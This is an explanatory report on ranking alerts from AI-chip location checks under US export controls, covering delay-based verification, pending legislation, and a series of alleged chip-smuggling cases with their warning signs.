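# Ranking AI chip-tracking alerts by risk using trade and customer data

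## What chip-tracking alerts show and why they need ranking

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the restrictions. Chips have still reached China, often through third countries. In response, lawmakers, researchers and, since late 2026, the chip designer Nvidia have backed repeated remote checks on whether a chip in use is where its buyer declared it to be. An alert is a notice that a check failed, contradicted the declared location or did not take place.

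Most alerts would probably have innocent causes, such as a server down for repair or a clerk's wrong address. Somebody has to triage them, deciding which to review first, how deeply to review them, and which to close. One way to do this is to give each alert a risk score based on shipment records, the histories of customers and resellers, and the amount of computing power at stake. No known government system does this for AI chips, so much of what follows concerns proposals and the experience of neighboring fields.

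### Who sells the chips, and what counts as diversion

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes several routes by which Nvidia's chips reach their operators. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or go through distributors, which rarely sell to the final customer and usually sell to resellers. There are only a few major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), but the resellers are numerous, small and scattered across the world. After two or three sales, the original seller may not know who the end user is, meaning the organization that finally receives and operates the chips.

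Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. BIS's rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations, covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so diversion can happen without a chip crossing a border. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they had "knowledge" of the plan, but they must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller remains liable, but proving the case against it may take company records and inspections abroad, which are hard to get without another government's help. A seller that received an alert and ignored it would probably find it harder to claim it did not know.

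### How a location check works

The leading method is delay-based location verification. It relies on the unique cryptographic key in each recent AI chip and on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. The chipmaker registers the chip's key and installs software that lets the chip answer challenges.
2. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
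3. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer, and a relay station close to the server cannot answer in the chip's place.
4. The server stops the clock, checks the signature against the registered key and turns the delay into a maximum distance.

The last step is a single formula, in which *d* is the distance between server and chip, *v* the signal speed and *t* the round-trip time:

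$$d \le \frac{v \cdot t}{2}$$

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and get a limit of 1,500 km. Both limits rule out Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and all of mainland China.

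A fast answer proves that the chip is near, but a slow one can also come from a nearby chip, because congestion, a roundabout route and the chip's own processing all add delay. At fiber speed, an answer after 30 milliseconds places the chip within 3,000 km, a circle that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald list three ways to cheat. An operator can lengthen the delay with a detour to blur the chip's position. It can shorten the delay with privately leased fiber to make the chip seem to be somewhere else. Or it can take over a landmark server and falsify the measurement. Leased fiber should work only against a check calibrated to ordinary internet routes, because no signal can beat a limit set at the speed of light. Avellar and Grunewald propose a dense network of landmarks near risky jurisdictions and a central registry that ties each chip to a place.

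A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so the method also can't detect it on a ship, in a customs shed or in a reseller's warehouse. If someone diverts chips before installation, no alert is triggered at that moment. The first possible sign is that a chip never checks in, which can be noticed only if someone recorded when its first check-in was due.

### Three kinds of alert

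A contradicted location is the strongest alert. Suppose the records place a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but it answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 2 milliseconds. Even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 300 km of Hong Kong, and no network fault can explain that. If the landmark is honest and nobody has extracted the key, the alert proves that the chip was not at its declared location. It does not prove diversion, because the operator may have moved the machine to another site that its license covers, or the registry may hold an old address. The alert also requires a landmark near the chip's actual location and an operator who lets the chip answer. A careful smuggler would keep the chip away from landmarks and stop it from answering, so the best evidence will tend to come from careless people and honest mistakes.

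A failed identity check means that a device responded, but its signature did not match the key on record. The device may be a substitute, or someone may have tampered with it. It may also be a legitimate but unregistered replacement, or a faulty software update may have caused the mismatch. The alert shows that the registered chip did not give a valid answer, but it does not show where that chip is now.

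A missing reply is the weakest alert and probably by far the most common. A late reply belongs in the same category, since neither confirms anything. A chip may fail to reply because of an outage, a firewall, maintenance, storage or retirement, or because it is in a Chinese data center with its outside connection cut. It may also have broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in which staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 chips a year to ordinary breakdowns alone. Missing replies have some value as evidence when they form a pattern, for example when a whole shipment never replies. They can also expose dummy servers like those prosecutors described in a 2026 smuggling indictment, because a dummy with the right serial number on a sticker may satisfy an inspector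 but cannot sign a challenge.

### Why the alerts need ranking

The case for ranking alerts is mostly arithmetic, which this table illustrates with invented counts. In the example, there are 10,000 alerts in a year, 100 of them come from real diversion, and reviewers can open 500.

| | Diverted | Not diverted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Not reviewed | 40 | 9,460 | 9,500 |
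| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

In this example, the base rate, the share of all alerts that come from real diversion, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Precision, the share of reviewed alerts that prove to be diversions, is 60 of 500, or 12%. Recall, the share of all diversions that the review catches, is 60 of 100, or 60%. A false positive is an alert or a high score for chips that were not diverted, and the reviewers open 440 of them.

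A precision of 12% is 12 times what random selection would achieve. Reviewers who picked 500 alerts at random would expect to find 5 diversions, and they would have to open 6,000 to find 60. The recall figure overstates the system's performance because it counts only diversions that raised an alert. If another 50 took place in transit without raising one, recall would fall from 60% to 40% (60 of 150).

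Nobody knows the real base rate of chip diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia said in October 2026 that authorities and the media had found only negligible diversion. That statement covers only detected diversion, which may differ from the total.

Raw alert counts can also mislead. One network failure at a large data center could set off thousands of alerts, so it makes sense to group related alerts into one case before ranking.

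### Where things stood in December 2026

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers could use to monitor their chips across data centers, in December 2025, before any law required such tracking. The company confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would be used against smuggling. Nvidia expanded its controls on November 30, 2026. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that some overseas cloud providers that specialize in AI will have to use the tool, which verifies their chips' identity and location for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center processors. If each were checked once a day and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason (an invented rate), there would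 be about 100 false positives daily.

The legal counterpart is the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill.

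The duty to report matters most for triage, and versions of the bill differ on it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length the committee's text, which calls for a final rule that "includes" a duty to inform BIS whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which the bill's Republican sponsor offered in June for the House defense bill, says the rule "may include" that duty. Both versions allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting, and both also cover evidence of tampering. The trigger is broad, since a missing reply is also a failure to confirm. BIS would therefore receive every kind of alert still unresolved after the grace period under the committee's wording, while the June wording would let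 the Commerce Department choose to receive none.

A proposed amendment is not yet law, or even the House's position, and its wording may have changed before the full House passed its defense bill, which it had done by mid-October according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The Senate's version also contains the Chip Security Act, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November. A Reuters summary of the Act, in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, describes a narrower duty for chipmakers to track their chips and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. The bill's wording may differ from this summary, but the difference in duty is large because requiring notice only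 after suspicion leaves the first round of triage to the chipmaker.

Other parts of Huizenga's text would shape the supply of alerts:

- The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to issue the final rule, so alerts under the law might not arrive before the end of 2027.
- The required mechanism could be a delay-based check, but also a periodic on-site audit or a trusted company's attestation, and it could vary by region and by party.
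- The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, without which a "declared location" means little.
- Nothing in the section would direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware.

No agreed text of the defense bill seems to have been public in the first days of December. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* said the bills were still under consideration and quoted the head of an advocacy group who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing.

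The main dispute is over feasibility. Representative Bill Foster, the Act's Democratic co-sponsor and a former physicist, told Reuters before the bill's introduction that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Trade associations also want the technology validated at global scale before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because nobody can validate the technology at scale until they are allowed to deploy it. The group points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chip. Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Infobae notes that Nvidia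 has not confirmed this.

Cost is a minor obstacle. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers, which is still small compared with a large chipmaker's profits. The industry's objection about scale is stronger. A prototype shows that the measurement works, but not how often a chip that is where it should be, in an ordinary data center, would fail the check and produce a false positive.

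On November 16, 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which National Law Review (2026) summarizes. The rule requires a license when a party knows that chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply after delivery, if a data center begins to provide such access with chips it already has. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the parties file monthly reports on each transaction. The rule also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's system of country tiers. Comments are open until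 January 19, 2027. Under the new rule, a chip can pass every location check because it is at its licensed location, yet still serve a customer whom the rule bars.

### Who might run triage

Avellar and Grunewald name BIS, exporters and independent auditors as the parties that could carry out verification in general, and the same three could sort the alerts. The chipmaker would see the alerts first. Nvidia's system measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs, so the company could dismiss an alert caused by a software fault within minutes. But it would be judging its own customers, and it has few people for the work. A New York Times investigation, published in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, found about three dozen trade-compliance staff among 42,000 employees. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer.

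An exporter further down the chain, such as a server builder, knows its buyer better than Nvidia does, but doesn't know where the chips go once that buyer resells them. An accredited auditor would have less reason to ignore problems, but no accreditation system exists yet, and auditors would need BIS to give them access to confidential export filings. BIS already has those filings and is the only one of the four with enforcement powers, but its staff is small for the task.

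Most likely, then, companies will clear the alerts caused by technical faults and BIS will rank the rest. The grace period in both House wordings suggests this division. But BIS would never see an alert that a company had wrongly dismissed, unless someone checked a sample of the alerts that companies had closed.

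## Warning signs in AI chip smuggling cases

A location alert identifies a chip, a place and a time, but shows very little about who bought the chip. Court papers are the best public record of the buyers. In November 2026, the US government said it had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Four American cases, one Singapore case and the record of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, are public in enough detail to compare. US agencies were investigating Megaspeed but had not announced charges against it. Most of the details below are allegations.

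### The Super Micro servers in New York

The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

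According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth went to China, all of it between late April and mid-May 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Brokers with Chinese customers worked with the defendants throughout, and false papers presented Company-1 as the end user.

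According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's own compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-center space for its purchases. The defendants allegedly staged thousands of dummy servers for inspection, including at an August 2025 company audit, and reused some of them for a Commerce Department check that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the dummies.

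The US Department of Justice did not say in its announcement what started the investigation. At the time of the announcement, Liaw and Sun were under arrest and Chang was a fugitive. Each faces three conspiracy counts, the most serious of which carries up to 20 years in prison.

The case is awkward for triage because the early signs worked. Staff saw that orders were growing too fast and stopped them, but the indictment alleges that senior colleagues with an interest in the sales then restarted them.

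### Three networks that bought inside the United States

On October 10, 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in Operation Gatekeeper, a case in the Southern District of Texas. According to court documents cited by the US Department of Justice, the exports and attempted exports totaled at least $160 million in Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

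The Wire China describes a $55.6 million purchase of 300 baseboards from the server maker Lenovo. The baseboards, which are the circuit boards that hold the processors, carried 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s in total, or eight chips per board. At that price of about $23,000 per chip, $160 million would buy roughly 6,900 chips.

The money for Hsu's deposit to Lenovo came from another company. Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount two days later. According to KEDT (2025), US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei called Hao Global a shell with "virtually no assets or resources" and said Hsu had received more than $50 million from companies and individuals with ties to China.

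The network allegedly used straw purchasers, who bought on behalf of hidden customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, workers in several US warehouses replaced the manufacturer's branding with an invented brand, and the paperwork described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". Covering Katy reports that Hsu inspected one consignment of chips in North Carolina in November 2024, and that it left for Singapore later that month and went on to Hong Kong without a license. Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment in Atlanta on February 24, 2025, the earliest enforcement step on the public timeline. Covering Katy puts that shipment at 32 chips, but the first installment of the Lenovo order was 32 baseboards with eight chips each, so if this was the same consignment, it held 256 chips.

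Hsu's sentencing was set for February 18, 2026. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the chief executive of a Virginia IT company, with conspiring to violate export-control law, and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, with conspiring to smuggle goods (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Both allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company.

The Florida case is smaller, and Morrison Foerster gives its size in money rather than chips. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over a front company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry. From September 2023, they allegedly used it to order advanced chips and send them to China through intermediaries, with fake contracts naming end users in Malaysia and Thailand. Nearly $4 million in wire transfers came from China. It is unclear from the public summary of the indictment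 how investigators found the scheme, and the four had not been tried at that stage.

A California case from August 2025 adds more warning signs than either earlier case. ALX Solutions was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips it exported. Its two owners, both Chinese nationals, allegedly shipped the chips through freight forwarders (companies that arrange transport for others) in Singapore and Malaysia, listed the forwarders as the final recipients, and described the chips as low-technology goods. ALX received about $1 million from a company in China that was not named in the shipping papers. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore (a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where they should be). The public record of the case ends with the criminal complaint.

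### The Singapore fraud charges

An anonymous tip started the Singapore case. CNA's *3 men charged with fraud* reports that police and customs officers raided 22 locations in February 2025 and arrested nine people, and that prosecutors charged three of them the next day. Aaron Woon and Alan Wei, of the Aperia group of companies, allegedly told server suppliers that the machines would stay with their authorized end users. Li Ming allegedly told Super Micro in 2023 that the end user was his own firm, Luxuriate Your Life. Prosecutors said the alleged fraud involved about US$250 million for Woon and Wei and US$140 million for Li, according to CNA's *About US$390 million involved in alleged fraud*.

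By November 2026 the case had grown to five people and six companies. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the newest defendant, Shi Bingjie, was an officer of two companies that acquired 917 Dell, Asus and Super Micro servers from Aperia International between May 2024 and February 2025, in 41 transactions totalling more than US$100 million. Shi and the two companies return to court on January 4, 2027.

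The Singapore charges concern fraud against suppliers and related offenses. Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's export controls, as one of its ministers told parliament before the arrests. Prosecutors there can win by proving that the buyers lied about who would receive the servers, without proving where the servers went. A conviction would therefore confirm a false end-user statement, but diversion would remain an inference. K. Shanmugam, then home affairs and law minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that Singapore did not know whether that was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). Authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia chips.

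### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its overseas business in Singapore. Nvidia admitted it to its cloud partner program within a few months. In early 2024, Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, between June 2024 and June 2025. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) identified these shipments from Malaysian trade records. Most of the chips came from Aivres, a California company owned by Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese firm on the US Entity List, so exports to it need a license that is often refused, but Aivres could buy from Nvidia freely because it is American. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, puts Megaspeed's total imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion through 2025.

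Times reporters who visited Speedmatrix's registered address found a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign. The address of Megaspeed's parent company was that of an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach the owner. Officials also noticed that Megaspeed's imports exceeded the capacity of its disclosed data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*.

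BIS opened its investigation in 2024. That September, one of its officials visited a data center in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much Megaspeed was buying, and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This worried officials because a company can show goods to an inspector and ship them out afterwards. Boxed equipment is also normal in a data center that is still being built. The people who described the visit to the Times said the government had no conclusive evidence that chips had gone on to China.

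In May 2025, BIS asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singapore police conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Legal 500's account of the agencies' public timeline includes no finding from that visit. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case.

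In October 2025, four months after the cutoff, an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that the company had visited Megaspeed's sites several times, most recently that week, and had found no evidence of diversion. He described a "small commercial cloud". That description is hard to reconcile with purchases of nearly $2 billion unless the visitors checked the number of machines against the sales records, and he did not say they had.

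Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request, apparently in early 2026, and found empty server racks and no chips, according to Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*. The empty racks show that the chips were not there that day, but not where they were or whether they had ever arrived. The Wall Street Journal has reported that some of Megaspeed's servers went from Malaysia to a company in Shanghai in violation of US controls, according to PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). The same report links Li Ming to Megaspeed's major decisions, although the Singapore charges do not name the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

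On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, including Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. BIS will now review license applications for them with a presumption of denial. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the BIS filing as citing a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not find in the listing that diversion had occurred, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

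### Which signs were visible, and when

The table compares the six records on eight warning signs. "Alleged" means that prosecutors or police claim the sign was present, "reported" means that journalists or researchers claim it was, and "suspected" means that officials have raised the possibility without conclusive evidence. A dash means only that the accounts above do not mention the sign.

| Sign | When visible | New York | Gatekeeper | Florida | ALX | Singapore | Megaspeed |
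|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly formed buyer | Before shipment | – | – | – | Alleged | – | Reported |
| Purchases out of scale with the business | Before shipment | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – | Reported |
| Shared or implausible address | Before shipment | – | – | – | – | – | Reported |
| Relabeled or misdescribed goods | After the sale | Alleged | Alleged | – | Alleged | – | – |
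| Onward shipment | After shipment | Alleged | Admitted | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Suspected |
| False end-user papers | To investigators | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – |
| Staged inspection | To investigators | Alleged | – | – | – | – | Suspected |
| Payment from an undisclosed party in China | To banks and investigators | – | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged | – | – |

Onward shipment appears in every column, but it is nearly the definition of the offense, so it doesn't help identify smuggling beforehand. False end-user papers are the next most common sign. The seller has these papers before anything ships, but they look genuine until someone visits the address or calls the supposed customer.

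Purchases out of scale with the business are by far the most common sign that a reviewer could check in advance, appearing in five of the six records. Janford Realtor, ordering AI chips, is an easy case. ALX belongs in the row because its customers had no apparent history of using such chips and nowhere to run them. In other cases, comparing purchases with the size of the business requires records that no single seller has. The Singapore defendants allegedly bought from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, each of which would have seen only its own share, and Megaspeed bought mostly from Aivres rather than directly from Nvidia. The false leases in New York were allegedly made to defeat this comparison, and a reviewer who checked them with the landlord or the power company might have caught the deception.

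The other two early signs, recent formation and a suspicious address, are weaker than their reputation suggests. Only ALX and Megaspeed were demonstrably new, and only Megaspeed had a suspicious address. The true answer may be yes for some entries marked with a dash, since Company-1 is anonymous and nobody has published when it was formed.

Lenovo received its deposit from a Texas company, so the payment did not look foreign to Lenovo. A bank could see $1.5 million arrive from Fortune Global and the same sum go to Lenovo two days later, but may not have known that the purchase involved controlled chips.

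### What a location alert would have added

None of these cases was discovered through chip tracking. Suppose every chip involved had been registered and due for regular location checks.

In the New York case, the first alert would have been a missing reply, which could also have come from a server still boxed in a warehouse. But by the August 2025 audit, servers worth $510 million would have failed to reply for three months, making that explanation less plausible. The auditors could then have asked for some of the machines to be switched on and connected, which would have exposed any dummies. Much would have depended on who received the alerts. Nvidia's staff had no part in the alleged scheme, whereas alerts sent to Super Micro might have been handled the same way as the holds on shipments.

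The Gatekeeper case shows a gap in schemes that register chips only on export. The network bought its chips inside the United States, supposedly for customers there or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, and such a scheme would have had no declared location for chips that were never declared as exports. If the chips had been registered at first sale, those that left for Singapore in November 2024 would have been overdue for a check-in by early 2025, around the time agents stopped the Atlanta shipment. The alert might have confirmed the agents' suspicion, but it probably would not have come before it.

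For ALX and the Florida network, the paperwork named places in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so a reply from a chip near a landmark in Hong Kong would have contradicted it. A missing reply would also have been more significant than usual for ALX, because freight forwarders do not run AI chips. A chip whose listed final recipient is a forwarder should prompt questions before any check is due. BIS learned the same thing from its failed end-use check, but it had to send someone to carry out that check.

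An alert could have been most useful to investigators in the Singapore case. They knew the servers had left for Malaysia but not whether they had stayed there. Timely replies to a landmark in Malaysia would have shown that the chips sending them were still in the country. Missing replies would not have answered the minister's question, but they would have given investigators a list of serial numbers to ask Malaysia about.

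Location checks could have supported either the suspicions about Megaspeed or its denials. The equipment in boxes in September 2024 would not have responded, but the company could have explained why. The chips that should have been in Indonesia would not have responded either, perhaps long before the police found empty racks. If nearly all of its chips had responded from Malaysia and Indonesia, that would have supported the company's denials far better than a tour of one data center. It would not have cleared Megaspeed of everything, because The Times reported that its data centers appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which a location check cannot detect.

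The best argument for an alert is a discovery that has led to no prosecution. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center's loan papers. A public warranty database listed the maker as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder. Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers of the site's servers to shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. About a year passed between the sale and the discovery, which happened only because a borrower had pledged the rack as collateral. A missed first check-in would have pointed to the Malaysian customer within weeks. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted this hardware,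 as IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site* notes.

### How far the cases can be trusted as a guide

There are only six records, and most of the people in them have not been convicted. A larger problem is that the records cover only diversions that were caught, so they are not a random sample. People who set up a shell company three weeks after a new rule, or appear on camera with a dummy server, are presumably easier to catch than people who do neither.

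An invented example shows how much uneven detection could matter. Suppose 100 buyers divert chips, of which 40 are newly formed companies and 60 are established ones. Authorities catch half of the new companies (20) and a tenth of the established ones (6). New companies then make up 77% of the caught cases but only 40% of the diverters. Suppose there are also 2,000 lawful buyers, of which 500, or 25%, are new. An analyst using only the caught cases would conclude that being new is about three times as common among diverters as among lawful buyers (77% against 25%), when it is actually 1.6 times as common (40% against 25%). Even with every diverter counted, only 40 of the 540 new companies, or 7%, would be diverting chips.

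A warning sign can also be the reason investigators opened a case. BIS went to Malaysia in 2024 because Megaspeed was buying so much, so large purchases naturally feature in the Megaspeed record. If reviewers then concentrate on large new buyers, they will find more diversion among them, and the established companies in the example will look cleaner than they are. Similarly, reporters visited the Speedmatrix storefront because Megaspeed was already under suspicion. Nobody has visited the registered addresses of a few hundred ordinary cloud companies, so we don't know how many of those addresses lead to an accounting firm.

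A different search method finds different diverters. C4ADS used trade data and Chinese government records instead of criminal cases, and it identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each, a tiny fraction of the sums in the Gatekeeper or New York cases. None of the cases above involved India. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips through companies without credentials in the field. This sample has its own bias because it includes only goods named openly in a document, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

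Lawful buyers share many of these traits. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips indirectly, so a reseller in the chain is normal. Companies that rent out AI computing are often only a few years old, because the demand is recent, and many borrow heavily to buy chips well before they have the customers to use them. Such a company would be spending far beyond its past revenue, and an inspector would find equipment still in boxes. Nvidia's compliance staff took Megaspeed for one of these companies and saw no red flags. They may have been careless, but if they were mistaken, the mistake is easy to understand.

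The more specific signs are stronger evidence of smuggling. Many honest companies are new, but it is harder to think of an honest reason for a freight forwarder to be the final user of AI chips, or for an undisclosed company in China to pay for servers supposedly going to Thailand. A reviewer with only these cases to go on would do best to give such contradictions the most weight and to treat a buyer's age or use of resellers as a reason to look up more records. Calculating how much weight each sign deserves would require counting how often it appears among lawful buyers, which prosecutors have no reason to do.

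## Matching alerts to shipment, customer and reseller records

Someone has to connect the chip in the alert to a sale, and the sale to a buyer, before a reviewer can notice that the chip's final recipient is a freight forwarder or that the buyer has nowhere to run its servers. Different companies and agencies hold these records, and few of them use the same identifier.

### From a chip to its end user

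In an invented example, a chip that should be running in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, has missed its first check-in. A server builder put the chip into a machine in the United States and sold the machine to a reseller in Singapore, which sold it to a Malaysian cloud company. The table shows how a reviewer would trace the chip, with estimated times.

| Link | Who holds the record | How soon a reviewer could see it | Where the link breaks |
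|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to server | Server builder | Same day, if the builder shares its assembly records | A repair replaces the chip or moves it to another machine |
| Server to first sale | Server builder or distributor | Days, on request | The server goes into a distributor's stock with no customer yet |
| Sale to export filing | Exporter and US agencies | Before shipment | The filing has quantities but no serial numbers |
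| Filing to license | BIS | Before shipment | The sale needed no license |
| First consignee to next buyer | Reseller abroad | Weeks, or never | The reseller refuses to answer, lies or has closed |
| Buyer to declared site | Buyer, or a registry if one exists | At once, but only if someone recorded it at the sale | The address is out of date or belongs to an office |
| Site to end user | Data-center operator | Weeks, or never | The building houses several companies' machines |

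An export filing describes goods by type, quantity and value. If the Singapore reseller received three shipments of identical servers in a month, the filings alone can't show which shipment contained the chip. But the government's filing system issues a transaction number for each filing it accepts. If the exporter stored this number next to the serial numbers on its packing list, the chip could be matched to its exact filing at almost no cost.

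A chip's paper trail is most likely to end when the chip is resold abroad. Until then, US companies and agencies hold the documents and BIS has authority to review them, although Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically it does so. After the resale, the next buyer's name is in a foreign reseller's records. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to trace every chip's full paper trail. They suggest tracing a random sample, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. They rate even this check as low in effectiveness, because a moderately resourced adversary can defeat it.

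A broken trail should add little to a risk score by itself, because Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips indirectly and the trail would break for many honest buyers too. It is more worrying if a reseller is still in business and has the records but won't name its customer.

### What the records contain and where they go wrong

The export filing is usually the earliest government record of a shipment. The exporter or its freight forwarder submits it before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection can all see it. But the exporter writes the description of the goods, so a search of filings for AI chips would miss any shipment described as "adapters", a label the Gatekeeper network used in its paperwork.

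A license file contains more information about the end user, but it records permission to export, not delivery. Exporters use only about half of the licenses that BIS approves, according to Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*. Counting every license as a shipment would therefore overstate what many buyers own. Many chips already in Malaysia or Singapore have no license file, because shipments there generally needed no license before November 19, 2026.

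Chipmakers and server builders have the most exact records, down to serial numbers, but each company sees only its own sales. A distributor's sales report shows the next buyer, usually a reseller. If the distributor enters that reseller as the "customer", a careless analyst may mistake it for the end user.

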